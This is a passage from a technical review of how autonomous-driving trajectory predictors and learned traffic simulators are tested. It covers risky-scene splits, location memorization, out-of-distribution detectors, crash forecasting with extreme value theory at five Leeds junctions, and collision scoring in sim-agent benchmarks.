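Wayformer has the lowest minFDE on the risky scenes, at 2.36 m. The baseline's best path typically ends more than 11 m from the true endpoint, but its collision rate is 5.3%, lower than Wayformer's 6.6%. The same is true with a random split, so a lack of risky training scenes can't be the main reason for Wayformer's higher collision rate.

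Displacement error measures the size of a mistake but not its direction. Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist with 1 m to spare. A forecast that puts the car 1 m too far from the cyclist has the same error as one that puts it 1 m too close, but the second predicts a collision. The "min" scores also leave out every predicted path except the one with the lowest error. If a car waits at a junction and one of its six predicted paths has it waiting, minFDE is low even if another path has it turning through oncoming traffic. A planner receives all six paths, so it may brake for an unlikely turn.

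In SafeShift, Stoler and colleagues held out the riskiest 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenes. The final displacement error of MTR, then the leading model on Waymo's public ranking, was 1.59 m on both the low-risk and the risky scenes, so this measure alone would not have shown that the model did worse on the risky ones. Its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 10.0%.

Collision rate is also flawed, because it assumes that the other road users stay on their recorded paths. If a model predicts that a car will turn in front of an oncoming driver, that driver might in reality have slowed to let it turn, but the measure still counts a collision. Even the recorded human tracks in SafeShift "collide" at a rate of 0.5% in the low-risk scenes and 1.7% in the risky ones. Real crashes are almost absent from the data, so most of these are probably close passes or tracking errors. Collision rate is more useful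 for comparing models than for estimating how often a forecast is dangerous.

### Unfamiliar scenes or just harder ones

The main objection to these tests is that risky scenes may be harder for any model, even one trained on many of them. People brake, swerve and negotiate more in such scenes, and their paths are less regular. *SAIL* (2026) finds that prediction error on nuScenes generally rises with collision risk (measured by 1/TTC), with some exceptions at horizons of one and two seconds.

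The baseline is a poor measure of how much harder the risky scenes are, because it ignores other road users. Its collision rate rose by 8% on the risky split and its minFDE by 3%, well below the averages for the transformers. These figures might suggest that difficulty explains about a quarter of the effect and unfamiliarity the rest. Difficulty may explain more than that, since scenes that are hard because of how people interact may make little difference to the baseline.

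The random-split results allow a more direct check. A random test set should contain about 15% risky scenes and 85% others. If keeping risky scenes out of training had hurt a model, the weighted average of its low-risk and risky errors should be higher than its error on the random test set. For Wayformer, the weighted average is

$$0.85 \times 2.11 + 0.15 \times 2.36 = 2.15\ \text{m}$$

which is below the 2.33 m it scored after training on a random split. SceneTransformer and MTR also come out lower (3.88 m against 4.33 m, and 3.24 m against 3.32 m). Only AutoBot did worse without the risky scenes, with 2.85 m against 2.50 m. The collision rates give a similar picture, with AutoBot clearly worse and the other three close to their random-split rates or below them. The same sum for MTR in SafeShift gives a collision rate of 5.5%, against 6.1% with a random split.

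This check is rough because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide a modest effect. Still, for three of the four transformers, error seems to rise on risky scenes more because they are harder to predict than because the models weren't trained on them. This doesn't show that the models would cope with a near-crash, since a random split adds back moderately risky scenes, but near-crashes are almost absent from both versions of the training set.

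A second split in the same study gives better evidence that unfamiliarity matters. Navarro and colleagues held out scenes with unusual road layouts, which turned out to be mostly long, straight corridors. The baseline's minFDE fell by 4.6% on these roads, so the driving itself was, if anything, easier to predict. All four transformers still got worse, by 7.6% to 36.6%. The contrast is informative because the baseline uses no map, so it could not have come to rely on familiar road layouts.

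In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) designed tests to try to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. They described each road user by two contexts. One is the road user's own situation, such as speed, lane and distance to a stop sign, and the other is the surrounding traffic, including closing speeds and where paths may cross. For each type of road user, a clustering algorithm sorted each context into 11 groups. In the milder test, both of a road user's contexts appeared in the training data, but never together. In the harsher test, at least one of the two was absent from the training data.

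Stoler and colleagues measured the difficulty of each case by using a Kalman filter to project a road user's current motion forward. The further the projection was from the true position, the more difficult the case. Both test sets were about 20% more difficult than their validation sets. To compensate, the researchers sorted the cases into difficulty classes and averaged the scores across classes, so that scores on a test set could not be worse just because it held more hard cases.

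After this balancing, the errors of a small version of MTR rose by an average of 5.0% in the milder test and 14.7% in the harsher one. Final displacement error in the harsher test rose from 4.33 m to 5.15 m. Since the two test sets were about equally difficult, difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the increase was about three times as large in the harsher test. New contexts seem to reduce accuracy more than new combinations of familiar contexts do.

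This only partly answers the objection. The Kalman filter measures how far a road user departs from steady motion. A driver who brakes gently for a red light may depart from it as much as one who brakes for a child, but braking for the child is surely harder to predict. LongComp also tested only one small model and did not report collision rates, the measure on which risky scenes had the largest effect in the other two studies.

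### Testing on streets the model already knows

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of unfamiliarity is to train two copies of a model on different data and test both on the same scenes. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) did this for location in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They studied NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a path for the automated vehicle. In this benchmark, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene, so a model may do well partly because it has memorized the street.

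Poh and colleagues redrew the split so that training and test areas hardly overlapped. For each model, they compared the version trained on the old split with the version trained on the new one, using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The three models that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split, on a scale where the best model reaches about 93. A simple model that uses no sensors, and so cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

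The loss was concentrated at places where a training drive from the old split had passed within 5 m in the same direction. For one model, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the old split also drew road layouts that no camera could see almost as accurately as visible ones, which is hard to explain unless they had memorized the layouts.

These tests are mostly of planners for the automated vehicle itself, so they are only indirect evidence about models of other road users. One system in the study, SparseDrive, also forecasts the motion of other cars. The minFDE of those forecasts was 1.22 m on a geographically separate split of nuScenes, compared with 0.99 m on the usual split. The two versions faced different test scenes here, which may account for some of the difference. Poh and colleagues cite earlier measurements of overlap in the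 usual splits of nuScenes (about 85%) and Argoverse 2 (about 54%), which suggests that ordinary scores for trajectory predictors may also overstate their accuracy.

An August 2026 study had reached the opposite conclusion after removing Pittsburgh from the training data and finding no drop in scores on a benchmark that partly uses computer-rendered views. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on the original recordings, two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Memory of places clearly affects scores on recorded scenes, but it is not yet known whether it also affects scores on rendered ones.

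No one appears to have run the matching experiment for risk on the Waymo data, which would train one copy of a predictor with risky scenes and another without them, then score both on one set of risky scenes. This would settle much of the argument about difficulty and require no new data.

### Removing road users, changing roads and shifting paths

Altered scenes give researchers tighter control, because they can change one thing and leave the rest alone. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) deleted road users whose absence should not change the forecast for the recording vehicle. Five people watched each Waymo validation scene and marked everyone who might influence that vehicle's driver. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one of the five, on average 13% of those in a scene.

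Deleting irrelevant road users changed the forecasts of every model tested. The average change in minADE was 0.07 to 0.23 m, or 25–38% of the original error. These figures include both increases and decreases in error, and many forecasts improved. The change was small in most scenes but exceeded a metre in a minority. In one scene, the vehicle turned right, but the model stopped predicting a right turn after irrelevant traffic was deleted. Training on more data made the models less sensitive to these deletions, as did deleting irrelevant road users at random during training.

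The labels are open to dispute. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that the labellers judged road users one at a time, whereas the test removes them in groups. Removing one parked car may make no difference to a driver, but removing a whole row leaves a wider road on which the driver might well go faster, so the forecast ought to change.

Navarro and colleagues have since built a harder version, which deletes the irrelevant road users only from the 15% of scenes that have the most of them. Mean minFDE was 21.1% higher than on the intact, less crowded validation scenes. The baseline receives no information about other road users, so the deletions cannot have affected it, but its minFDE was still 12.3% higher. Much of the increase must therefore come from the choice of scenes. The transformers' average increase was 23.3%, and perhaps half of that comes from the deletions and from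 training on less crowded traffic.

*Beyond ADE and FDE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compared different kinds of road, testing an older predictor called AgentFormer on real curved and straight roads in nuScenes. Its final error was 4.97 m on curves and 3.81 m on straights. Without map information, the errors rose to 5.41 m and 4.15 m. That is an increase of about 9% on both kinds of road, which hardly supports the paper's claim of a dangerous over-reliance on maps. It may even mean that the model makes too little use of the map on bends, where the map should help most. Curves are also common in the training data, so comparing them with straights tests the effect of difficulty more than that of unfamiliar roads.

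Simulation lets researchers script the whole encounter. In *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested the predictor LaneGCN in five scripted scenarios, using a search program to find settings that made it fail. LaneGCN's minFDE was 0.15 m when an oncoming vehicle drove nearly straight, and 1.1 m when that vehicle turned left across the junction while the automated vehicle turned right. Because the vehicles it had to forecast were scripted, these errors don't show how well it would have forecast people.

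Adversarial tests alter a vehicle's recorded path to make the forecast less accurate. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, used a method from a 2022 study of such attacks to shift paths by about 0.5 m on average and at most 1 m. They kept speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) close to their usual range. Average displacement error (ADE) rose from 1.17 m to 2.89 m, averaged over two predictors and three datasets.

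Such a small change can have a large effect because predictors extend recent motion into the future. If a car appears to drift 0.5 m sideways over one second, a predictor that extends this drift for five seconds puts the car 2.5 m to the side, most of the way into the next lane.

Navarro and colleagues object that adversarial scenes can be implausible, so a high error may come from unrealistic motion rather than a weakness in the model. Limits on speed and acceleration help, but a path can respect every limit and still be one that no driver would take. If the test keeps the original future as the right answer, it can also mark sensible forecasts as errors, such as predicting a lane change when a car drifts towards the next lane. Guo and Su argue that their shifts imitate real hazards, such as sensor faults, snow and an emergency vehicle cutting in. However, they did not check the altered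 paths against recordings of those hazards, so the 148% increase is a better measure of the predictors' sensitivity than of their error on a snowy road.

### Whether predictors signal their own failures

A bad forecast is less dangerous if the predictor also reports low confidence, because the planner can then slow down. Guo and Su write that failures in unfamiliar conditions are often silent, meaning the forecast still looks reasonable and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise. They cite a general survey of methods for detecting unfamiliar data, which is weak support for a claim about traffic.

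The results of Navarro and colleagues contain some more direct evidence. Besides minFDE they report a score called Brier-FDE, which adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the likelihood that the model gave to its best path. Subtracting one score from the other leaves the average penalty. A model that became unsure and gave all six paths equal likelihood would have a penalty of

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 = 0.694$$

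Between the low-risk and the risky scenes, Wayformer's average penalty went from 0.479 to 0.491, SceneTransformer's from 0.466 to 0.490 and MTR's from 0.519 to 0.510. Their errors rose by 8–11% over the same scenes, but the small changes in penalty give little sign that the models' confidence fell. AutoBot's penalty was 0.694 or 0.695 on every split, which is what equal likelihoods would produce, so its likelihoods apparently carry no information, even on ordinary traffic. However, a predictor can also represent uncertainty by widening the area around each path, which these scores don't measure.

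Because of such doubts, some researchers add a separate detector of unfamiliar scenes. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) bases its detector on gradients, which are also used to train the network. Calculating a gradient requires a right answer to compare with the forecast, but on the road the future is not yet known, so the detector splits the observed past into two halves and predicts the second from the first. It then calculates how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to correct that prediction. A large gradient suggests an unfamiliar scene. The original predictor is unchanged, and the calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds.

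Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that they give a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 50%. De Vita and colleagues tested their detector on Shifts, a dataset whose test scenes include new cities and new weather. It scored 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. Four baselines published with the dataset scored between 50.9% and 52.8%, close to guessing. These low scores don't quite prove silent failure, because a quiet street in a new city may be easy to predict, and a confident forecast there would be justified.

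De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from the Argoverse training data and tested whether the detector could detect them. AUROC was 70–71% for turns and 79.2% for high speeds. But the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. They suspect that training had not converged properly. The reversal is a serious weakness for a detector in a car, because nobody can tell in advance whether a high or a low score should trigger a warning.

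The detector did much better at predicting simulated crashes. One second before impact, it separated collision runs from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.9% in merging, 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. All the vehicles were computer-controlled, and half of the test runs ended in a collision. Simpler detectors also scored at least 99% on merging, so merging was an easy test. One second also leaves little time to brake. A car closing at 10 m/s is only 10 m away, and even hard braking would use up more than half of that distance.

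Guo and Su instead watch for a lasting change in prediction errors. Errors in normal traffic already switch between a low level on calm stretches and a higher one in busy interactions, so a simple alarm on large errors would go off constantly. Their monitor, a form of changepoint detection, first learns the normal pattern of pairs of successive errors. It then groups new errors into blocks of 50 and measures the distance $D_k$ between the pattern in block $k$ and the normal one. A running total builds up whenever that distance exceeds an allowance $\zeta$:

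$$W_k = \max\{0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}$$

The alarm sounds when $W_k$ passes a threshold. With $\zeta = 0.05$, the value Guo and Su use, a block at distance 0.05 adds nothing to the total. Consecutive blocks at 0.25 add 0.2 each, so the total would pass a threshold of 0.9 at the fifth block. The effect of a single odd block soon fades. The method has mathematical guarantees on the average delay and the time between false alarms.

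The monitor's AUROC was 93% on highway data, 89% on mixed urban traffic and 84% on dense, unstructured traffic in Beijing. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, it also raises false alarms on 24%, 31% and 39% of familiar ones, respectively. These false alarm rates matter because unfamiliar cases are rare. If one stretch of driving in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then out of 100,000 highway stretches the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 24,000 false alarms, or roughly 250 for each correct one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar cases.

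The monitor is also limited by timing, because it relies on the prediction error, which can be measured only after the predicted moments have passed. This delay is acceptable in snow or an unfamiliar city, where conditions stay unusual for minutes, but in a two-second conflict the alarm would come after the outcome. The test also used the artificially shifted paths described above as its unfamiliar scenes, so the results don't show whether the monitor responds to real danger.

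### How few near-crashes the tests contain

Almost none of these experiments tests a predictor on a near-crash. Navarro and colleagues used 45,000 scenes of about nine seconds each, or 114 hours in total. The 100-Car study found one near-crash per 57 hours. At that rate, the vehicles whose paths the models predict would have about two near-crashes in all 45,000 scenes. Waymo selected its scenes for interesting interactions, so the real number may be higher, but even 20 near-crashes would make up only 0.3% of the roughly 6,750 scenes in the risky test set. The results on that set mostly describe busy junctions, close passes and drivers who slowed down in good time.

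Ning, Bian and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *From Cues to Horizons*, they trained and tested a predictor on SHRP2 recordings of safe driving, near-crashes and crashes. The predictor estimates how risk will develop along each possible path, and its minFDE at five seconds was 29.1% lower than that of existing models. This shows that real near-crashes can be used in such tests, but the 29.1% figure pools them with safe driving. The predictor had also trained on dangerous events, so the result doesn't show how a model trained only on routine traffic would extrapolate to them. At least one experiment, on the gaps drivers accept when crossing traffic, has held out the most extreme cases to test extrapolation.

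## Simulated traffic checked against real conflicts and crash records

Closed-loop simulation can show the consequences of an agent's mistakes. Researchers put learned agents in a digital copy of a real junction, let them respond to one another for hours, and compare the resulting conflicts and crashes with those recorded at the real junction.

Some researchers had already started to check behaviour rather than distance. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* checked whether a driver model chose a plausible manoeuvre in lane-change situations, and then whether it carried it out safely. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) applied similar tests to three learned predictors trained on recordings from two American highways. All three reproduced the tendency for a vehicle that is clearly ahead at a merge to go first. They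 were less good at predicting when drivers change lanes to let someone in, and they did not leave gaps as people do during lane changes. Those models are now old and the traffic was routine, but the study showed that a model can reproduce who goes first at a merge and still have unrealistic safety margins.

### Five junctions in Leeds

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared simulated traffic with crash records. They aimed to help engineers predict how dangerous a junction will be before building it, when there is no local traffic to film and no crash history. They therefore tested the simulation on existing junctions without tuning the driver models to them.

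All five junctions had four arms and traffic lights. Police had recorded 17 crashes between vehicles there from 2021 to 2023, or 0.33 to 2.67 a year at each junction. The learned model, Control-ITRA from the company Inverted AI, had been trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. It was compared with the Wiedemann model, a set of driving rules from 1974, run in the traffic simulator SUMO with its default settings. Each model simulated the weekday rush hour five times at every junction, with about the right number of vehicles.

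The learned model's traffic resembled real traffic more closely than the Wiedemann model's did. Liu and colleagues measured this with the KL-divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For time-to-collision (TTC), the divergence from real data was 0.025 for the learned model and 0.106 for the Wiedemann model. For speed, the figures were 0.096 and 0.292. The real data came from other junctions with traffic lights, so the comparison shows a general likeness to real traffic, not a match with traffic in Leeds. Vehicles in the learned model never exceeded 10 m/s (36 km/h), perhaps because the training data contained few higher speeds.

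### Estimating crashes from conflicts

If a junction has one crash a year, a realistic simulation of it would produce one crash in 8,760 simulated hours, on average. The learned model needed about ten hours of computing for each simulated hour, so a single crash would take about ten years to appear. Liu and colleagues instead estimated crash rates from conflicts using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the most extreme observations to estimate the chance of even more extreme events. Engineers also use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

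The method starts with the lowest TTC in each conflict and reverses its sign, so that a higher value means more danger and zero means contact. A TTC of 1.1 seconds becomes −1.1. The analyst then picks a threshold $u$ and keeps only the conflicts beyond it. If $y$ is the amount by which a conflict exceeds the threshold, its distribution should be close to a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$G(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

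$G(y)$ is the share of these conflicts that exceed the threshold by no more than $y$. The scale $\sigma$ sets how far the values spread, and the shape $\xi$ sets how the tail ends. With a positive $\xi$ the tail goes on for ever, and with a negative one it stops at a definite point. A crash means reaching zero, which is $-u$ above the threshold, so the chance of a crash is

$$R = \left(1 - \xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

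Liu and colleagues multiply $R$ by $T/t$ to get crashes per year, where $T$ is the number of hours in a year and $t$ is the number of hours observed.

The method assumes that crashes are the far end of the same distribution as conflicts. Jiao and colleagues go further and treat both as extremes of ordinary interactions. This is reasonable if a crash is a close call that went slightly worse. But if many crashes happen because a driver never reacts, conflicts that drivers resolved may be a poor guide to how often such crashes happen.

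### How well the forecasts matched the records

The table gives the results for the learned model. For the third column, Liu and colleagues fitted the distribution to each one-hour run and averaged the five forecasts. For the fourth, they pooled the conflicts from all five runs and fitted the distribution once.

| Junction | Recorded crashes a year (95% interval) | Forecast, separate fits | Forecast, pooled fit | Simulated crashes, scaled to a year |
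|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | inside interval | inside interval | 0 |
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

With separate fits, the forecast fell inside the confidence interval at all five junctions. With pooled fits, it did so at three.

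The Wiedemann model gave no useful forecast at any of the five junctions. At four of them $\xi$ was below −1, where the usual fitting method becomes unreliable, and at the fifth the forecast was zero. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the Intelligent Driver Model, another common set of rules for following the car ahead, and again every forecast was invalid or zero.

That comparison puts the rule-based models at a disadvantage. Earlier researchers had obtained usable forecasts from the Wiedemann model, but only after tuning it to recorded trajectories from the junctions they studied. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings, because an unbuilt junction has no trajectories to tune to. Their result therefore favours a ready-made learned model over untuned rules for this task. We can't infer from it how a mechanistic model of perception and braking would have done, because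 both rule-based models were designed to reproduce traffic flow. We also can't infer how other learned models would do, because the study tested only one.

The five-out-of-five result is also fairly weak evidence of accuracy, because each confidence interval is based on only one to eight crashes and is therefore wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals. A guess of 1.2 everywhere has an average error of 0.65 crashes a year, against 0.61 for the separate fits. But choosing 1.2 requires seeing the crash records, which the simulation did not use. The forecasts had the right order of magnitude and correctly ranked junction d first, which is an achievement for a model that had never been tuned to Leeds.

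### How fragile the estimates are

With the same simulated conflicts, pooling cut the forecast at junction b from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, even though it should make estimates steadier because each fit has five times as much data.

The cause is the negative shape parameter. All five pooled fits have one, so each tail stops at $u + \sigma/|\xi|$. At junction c, where $u$ is −1.5, $\sigma$ is 0.42 and $\xi$ is −0.33, the end of the tail is

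$$-1.5 + \frac{0.42}{0.33} = -0.23$$

Under this fit, TTC cannot fall below 0.23 seconds, so a crash is impossible. But police recorded two crashes there in three years, and one of the five simulated hours that supplied the conflicts also included a crash.

At junction d, $u$ is −0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.21 and $\xi$ is −0.15, so the tail ends at −0.8 + 1.4 = +0.6. Crashes are possible, with a chance of

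$$R = \left(1 - \frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.21}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 0.0035$$

Multiplying by 8,760/5 gives about six crashes a year, which is above both the published forecast of 2.11 and the upper end of the confidence interval. Rounding in the published parameters can move the result between roughly four and eight, which doesn't explain the whole difference.

Junctions b and e have almost the same pooled fit. Both have a threshold of −1.40 and a shape of −0.28, and their scales are 0.40 and 0.41. Their tails end just past zero, so this small difference in scale matters. The published forecasts are 0.01 for junction b and 0.04 for junction e. The forecast for b counts as a miss and the one for e as a hit, because the interval for e happens to reach down to 0.01.

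Other researchers have had the same difficulties. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) notes that the shape parameter is hard to estimate accurately. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) states that choosing a threshold subjectively can bias the result, so it estimates the threshold together with the other parameters. Liu and colleagues followed the standard practice of choosing their thresholds by looking for stable stretches in plots. Their thresholds for the separate fits at junction c ranged from −1.6 to −1.1.

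The scaling step treats every hour of the year as a weekday rush hour, which should push the forecasts up. As published, it also leaves out the number of conflicts that passed the threshold, which should push them down. $R$ is the chance that one such conflict becomes a crash, so for the same $R$, a junction with 50 of them should have 50 times as many crashes as a junction with one. The two effects may partly cancel out, so some of the agreement with the crash records may be luck.

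### Counting the simulated crashes

For the last column of the table, Liu and colleagues counted the crashes in the learned simulation and scaled them up to a year, without using extreme value theory. None of the five results fell inside its interval, and with only five hours of simulation, none could have. One crash in five hours scales to 8,760/5, or 1,752 a year, so the only possible results are zero and multiples of 1,752.

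We can therefore learn very little from the three zeros. A perfect simulation of those junctions would almost certainly have produced no crash in five hours, but a model that produced 1,000 crashes a year at one junction would also produce none in five hours more than half the time. The single crash at junction c is slightly more informative. If the simulated rate had matched the recorded one, the chance of a crash in five hours would have been about 1 in 2,600. The model probably produces crashes too often there, but one crash isn't enough to estimate by how much.

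The simulation clearly fails at junction d. It produced 27 crashes in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, or nearly 18,000 times the recorded rate. Even if the police in Leeds missed as large a share of crashes as police did in the 100-Car study, the simulated rate would still be more than 3,000 times too high.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of crashes in the training data. That is plausible, but scarcity should affect every junction, and 27 of the 28 crashes happened at junction d. The digital map of that junction may have contained an error, or the model may have performed poorly there because the layout was unlike those in its training data. Junction d also has the worst real safety record, so the model may be overestimating a real danger. The study does not analyse the crashes individually, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

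At junction d, the tail of the simulated conflicts implies about two crashes a year, but the same simulation produced crashes at more than 20,000 times that rate. If these crashes were close calls that went slightly worse, the two figures should be similar. The crashes probably have another cause, such as agents driving into each other in situations that people would handle without difficulty.

This suggests that learned models may capture how people get into and out of conflicts, because ordinary recordings contain many examples, but not how people crash. Even the claim about conflicts is uncertain. Liu and colleagues write that the training data contain abundant near-crashes, but their method selects conflicts by TTC, with thresholds between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds in the pooled fits. Encounters with a TTC that short often need no emergency manoeuvre, especially at a junction where paths cross.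 The study also looked only at how close the vehicles came, not at whether the agents braked or steered as people do in a near-crash.

### Crashes made from near-crashes

Researchers can also create simulated crashes by removing the driver's reaction from a recording in which nobody crashed. Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, did this and compared the results with real crashes. They used 131 rear-end near-crashes from SHRP2 and 378 episodes from highD, a set of drone recordings of ordinary traffic on German motorways. In each highD episode, the car ahead braked at 2 m/s² or more.

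In each case, the following car was kept at a constant speed from when the car ahead started to brake until the two collided, as if its driver were asleep. The real crashes were 134 rear-end collisions on German highways, taken from GIDAS, a project that investigates and reconstructs crashes in detail.

Although a sleeping driver is close to the worst case, the artificial crashes had much lower impact speeds than the real ones. The two cars' speeds initially differed by no more than 10 km/h in 89% of the highD cases and 75% of the SHRP2 cases, but in only 13% of the real crashes. The SHRP2 cases matched the real crashes in the time from the start of braking to impact, while the highD cases took much longer to reach a collision.

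Olleja (2026) traces much of the difference to missing types of crash in his doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*. In more than half of the real crashes, the car ahead had not braked but was slow or standing still when the driver behind approached at speed. The 2022 method could not produce such crashes because it used only cases in which the car ahead braked. Adding them from highD would not be easy, since nearly all the vehicles in that dataset were following one another at similar speeds.

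Part of the gap comes from the real crash data. GIDAS reconstructs a crash only if somebody was injured, as Olleja (2024) points out in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, so minor collisions are missing from the comparison. The SHRP2 cases also came from many types of American road. The highD comparison is cleaner because both datasets come from German highways, but injury crashes would still be more severe than the average crash.

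The difference matters when developers use such crashes to test safety systems. Olleja and colleagues applied a simple automatic emergency braking system to all three sets. It prevented 84% of the real crashes, 91% of those made from SHRP2 and 97% of those made from highD. A developer who relied on the highD set would expect 3% of crashes to remain, but 16% of the real ones did.

This experiment shows that adding a driver's failure to everyday recordings isn't enough to produce typical injury crashes, because the recordings also lack high closing speeds. It used no learned model, so it is evidence about the data rather than about any simulator. Olleja suspects that traffic simulations based on everyday driving have the same problem, but calls this speculation. Some developers start from records of real crashes instead, as in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World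 Crash Priors* (2026).

### Tuning a simulator to the crash record

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built NeuralNDE, a learned simulator with a realistic crash rate. It simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had recorded both ordinary traffic and crashes. Its neural network reproduced normal speeds, distances and yielding. In dangerous situations, however, vehicles controlled by the network alone crashed unrealistically often. Yan and colleagues think this happened because such situations were rare in the training data.

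To fix this, the researchers added a second network, trained on physics and driving rules, that changes the first network's next moves to safe ones when they would lead to a conflict. They also added a "conflict critic", which lets some of the dangerous moves through unchanged. They set how often this happens so that the simulation matched real crash statistics, including the crash rate and the mix of crash types. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

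The researchers tuned the simulator to that rate, so the match shows that the tuning worked, not that the network had learned how people crash. The network's behaviour without the additions suggests that it had not. Yan and colleagues also report a realistic distribution of crash severity, calculated from each vehicle's change in speed on impact. If they did not tune for severity as well, this is stronger evidence than the matching rate. According to Olleja's thesis, no traffic-simulation study appears to have checked the severity of its crashes, but NeuralNDE seems to be at least a partial exception, for one roundabout.

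This kind of tuning requires crash records, which don't exist for a junction that hasn't been built. It may also become invalid when automated vehicles join the traffic, because the researchers set the probability using crashes between human drivers.

### What simulation benchmarks measure about collisions

Most developers of simulated traffic agents test them on public benchmarks rather than against crash records. One of the best known benchmarks is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a model receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For each road user, the scoring program uses the 32 simulations to estimate how likely the model was to produce the recorded behaviour. It does this for several features, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object and time to collision, and combines the results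 into one score.

The score includes a yes-or-no feature for whether a road user hit something. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of the field, notes that collisions and road departures typically count double. The recordings contain almost no real crashes, so a model almost always scores best by avoiding collisions. The benchmark can penalise agents that crash too often, but it has hardly any human crashes to compare with theirs.

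Eight seconds is also too short to show whether an agent's crash rate is realistic. The drivers in the 100-Car study had one crash per 524 hours, or one per 236,000 eight-second periods. An agent that collided in one of every 1,000 periods would crash more than 200 times as often as those drivers. Collisions make up 25% of the score, according to Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. This agent would therefore lose only about 0.00025 points, on a scale where an exact copy of the recordings scores about 0.82.

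Cornelisse, who builds traffic simulations, also found that the scoring ignores how serious a collision is. Adding one collision to each of the 32 versions lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding collisions at every moment of a single version barely changed it.

Errors in the recordings are another problem. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded tracks contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse considers nearly all of these to be labelling errors. She then scored an imaginary driver that moved exactly as in the recordings but never collided or left the road. Its score of 0.72 would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the public ranking. Much of that loss must come from the road departures, which are far more common than the false collisions. Still, a developer who pursues the last few points on this benchmark may partly be teaching the model to copy errors in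 the data.

Other benchmarks report collisions directly, and the rates can be high. On recordings from the nuPlan dataset, *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate of 8.14% for its learned simulator, against 23.91% for the next-best method. Even the lower rate is far higher than on any real road.

A low collision rate doesn't prove that simulated traffic is realistic either. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) ran SUMO's rule-based traffic on scenes from the Waymo data. SUMO scored 0.653 for realism and had few collisions, even in 60-second runs. Its rules are designed to keep vehicles apart. In the Leeds simulation, they produced no crashes, but the conflicts were too unrealistic to use for forecasting.

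## How people respond in near-crashes: field records and driving-simulator experiments

Field recordings and simulator experiments both contradict the long-held view in traffic engineering that reaction time is a more or less fixed property of the driver. An influential review from 2000 put it at 0.70–0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one, such as brake lights coming on ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as a car pulling out. If those figures held everywhere, developers could simply build the right delay into a simulated driver.

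### Drivers brake sooner when the danger is greater

Drivers' response times seem to depend on the situation rather than being fixed. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of experiments in which the vehicle ahead brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two vehicles when the front one started braking accounted for 88% of the variation.

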